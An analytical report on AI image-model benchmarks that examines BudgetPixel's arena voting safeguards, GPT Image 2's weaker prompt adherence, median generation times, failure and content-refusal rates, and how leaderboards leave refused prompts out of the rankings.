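BudgetPixel's *Arena prompts and methodology* describes several protections against careless voting. Some pairs include one picture that people clearly prefer, and voters who repeatedly fail to choose it lose influence. Votes from people who haven't signed in count half as much, and BudgetPixel drops them once a category has enough votes from signed-in members. But BudgetPixel gives signed-in members credits for voting and lets paying members add prompts, so the results reflect its customers' tastes.

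GPT Image 2 ranked first of 24 for glamour photography but only ninth for prompt adherence, where BudgetPixel asks voters to check that every object is present, in the right number and the right place. It struggled with the eleven prompts that begin with the word "exactly" and describe a simple arrangement, such as six pears in three colours with a blue plate above the middle pair. Its average vote share on these was 33%, and on the pear prompt it was 7%. It averaged 58% on the category's other prompts with published shares, which were mostly scenes with people.

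Each model gets only about 20 votes per prompt, so the 7% could be partly bad luck, but the gap between the two averages is harder to explain by luck. That gap fits the low counting score in GenOlympiad and OpenAI's warning that the model may have trouble placing things precisely. A low share of votes doesn't prove that GPT Image 2 miscounted the pears, because if every model drew six, voters would have chosen on looks.

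### Generation times

BudgetPixel measured a median of 59.3 seconds for a square picture from GPT Image 2 at default settings, under which OpenAI's software chooses the quality. BudgetPixel charged six cents a picture, slightly above OpenAI's price for medium quality, so most were probably at or near that quality.

BudgetPixel's *Best AI image models for typography* (2026) gives times for newer models in November:

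| Model | Median time |
|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (October) | 59.3 seconds |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | 33.0 seconds |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 26.7 seconds |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 15.5 seconds |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 14.9 seconds |
| Muse Image | 13.2 seconds |

The original Nano Banana 2 is missing from that comparison, but IMG.LY's *Nano Banana 2 Benchmark Results* gives it a median time of 13.2 seconds over 111 pictures. IMG.LY sells image-editing software and accessed the model through a reseller, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with BudgetPixel's. However, the figure is close to the times for Google's other models, and a difference in testers wouldn't easily explain a gap of about four times.

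OpenAI advertised GPT Image 2.5 Flare as having a 50% shorter waiting time than GPT Image 2, which is close to the 55% reduction BudgetPixel measured.

Microsoft's claim needs more care because Microsoft is a competitor and gives no times or test method. Microsoft AI says that MAI-Image-2.6-Flash is 2.8 times as fast as GPT Image 2 at medium quality. If BudgetPixel's median for GPT Image 2 is right, the Flash model would take about 21 seconds. The claim covers only the Flash version, which the Artificial Analysis panel rated 66 points below GPT Image 2 in text to image. The full MAI-Image-2.6 was 23 points below.

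In the same announcement, Microsoft claims the world's best "price-per-Elo performance" for MAI-Image-2.6. If that means price divided by rating, the ratio is meaningless, because the zero point of each leaderboard's ratings is arbitrary.

Artificial Analysis has a better method for measuring speed. It says it sends a new prompt every two hours, includes the time to download the image, and takes the median of the successful requests over three days, usually about 36. Its charted results for GPT Image 2 are for the high-quality setting, which is slower and has the $211 price.

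A median also doesn't show the longest waits. OpenAI warns that complex prompts can take up to two minutes, but one BudgetPixel picture of a yoga class took 7 minutes and 37.5 seconds. Such delays matter most for people waiting at a screen and for apps that are meant to reply quickly.

Generation times matter less for the 10,000 product images because developers can send many requests at once. Making the images one after another, at 59.3 seconds each, would take almost seven days. OpenAI allows 20, 150 or 250 images a minute, depending on the customer's account level. At 150 a minute, the whole job would take a little over an hour.

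### Failures and refusals

BudgetPixel reports a failure rate of 0.7% for GPT Image 2 across 306 attempts, or about two failures. That is too few to show a reliable difference from Nano Banana 2.1's rate of 1.5%. Failures can also come from the connection between the seller and the developer, so the rate partly measures the service as well as the model.

The 0.7% failure rate excludes a bigger problem, the 26 prompts that GPT Image 2 refused on content grounds. The model's 303 pictures for the board and two failures add up to 305, almost exactly the number of attempts, so that number can't include the refusals. With the refusals counted, about 28 of 332 requests, or 8%, produced no picture.

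BudgetPixel bans brands, real people and minors from its prompts, so it considered the refused prompts acceptable. Its glamour category includes requests for people in revealing clothes, which seem the most likely to be refused, so the same refusal rate is unlikely to apply to ordinary product photos.

OpenAI's filter can block a request when it checks the prompt and any supplied pictures, or after the model has made an image. Either way, the developer gets an error instead of a picture. OpenAI also offers a less restrictive filter setting, so two testers who send the same prompts under different settings can get different refusal rates.

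### How rankings treat a missing picture

A model usually can't lose a vote by refusing a prompt. BudgetPixel's *AI Image Model Arena* (2026) explains that the site makes one picture per model and prompt in advance, and voters then compare the finished pictures, so GPT Image 2 has no picture to enter if it refuses. Artificial Analysis also builds every comparison from two finished outputs, with no mention in its rules of counting a refusal as a loss.

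The ratings therefore describe how good a model's pictures are when it makes them. A customer who needs a picture every time might prefer to count refusals as losses, which could change a close ranking. The panel's ratings predict that GPT Image 2 wins 57% of comparisons with Nano Banana 2. If GPT Image 2 refused 8% of prompts and Nano Banana 2 refused none, counting refusals as losses would reduce that win rate to about 52% (0.92 × 57%) and shrink GPT Image 2's lead from 47 points to about 17. This is close to the worst case for GPT Image 2, since Google's model refuses some requests too.

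Leaving out refusals can also distort the ranking within a category. GPT Image 2's first place for glamour covers only the prompts it accepted. If it refused the more revealing ones, its rivals competed on those without it, and nobody knows how its pictures would have done.

Fixed-prompt benchmarks can more easily score a missing picture as zero, as Wang and colleagues did in part of their spatial test. The zeros lowered GPT Image 2's score by about three points, equal to half its lead over Nano Banana 2 in the main results. However, the files may have been missing for reasons other than refusals.
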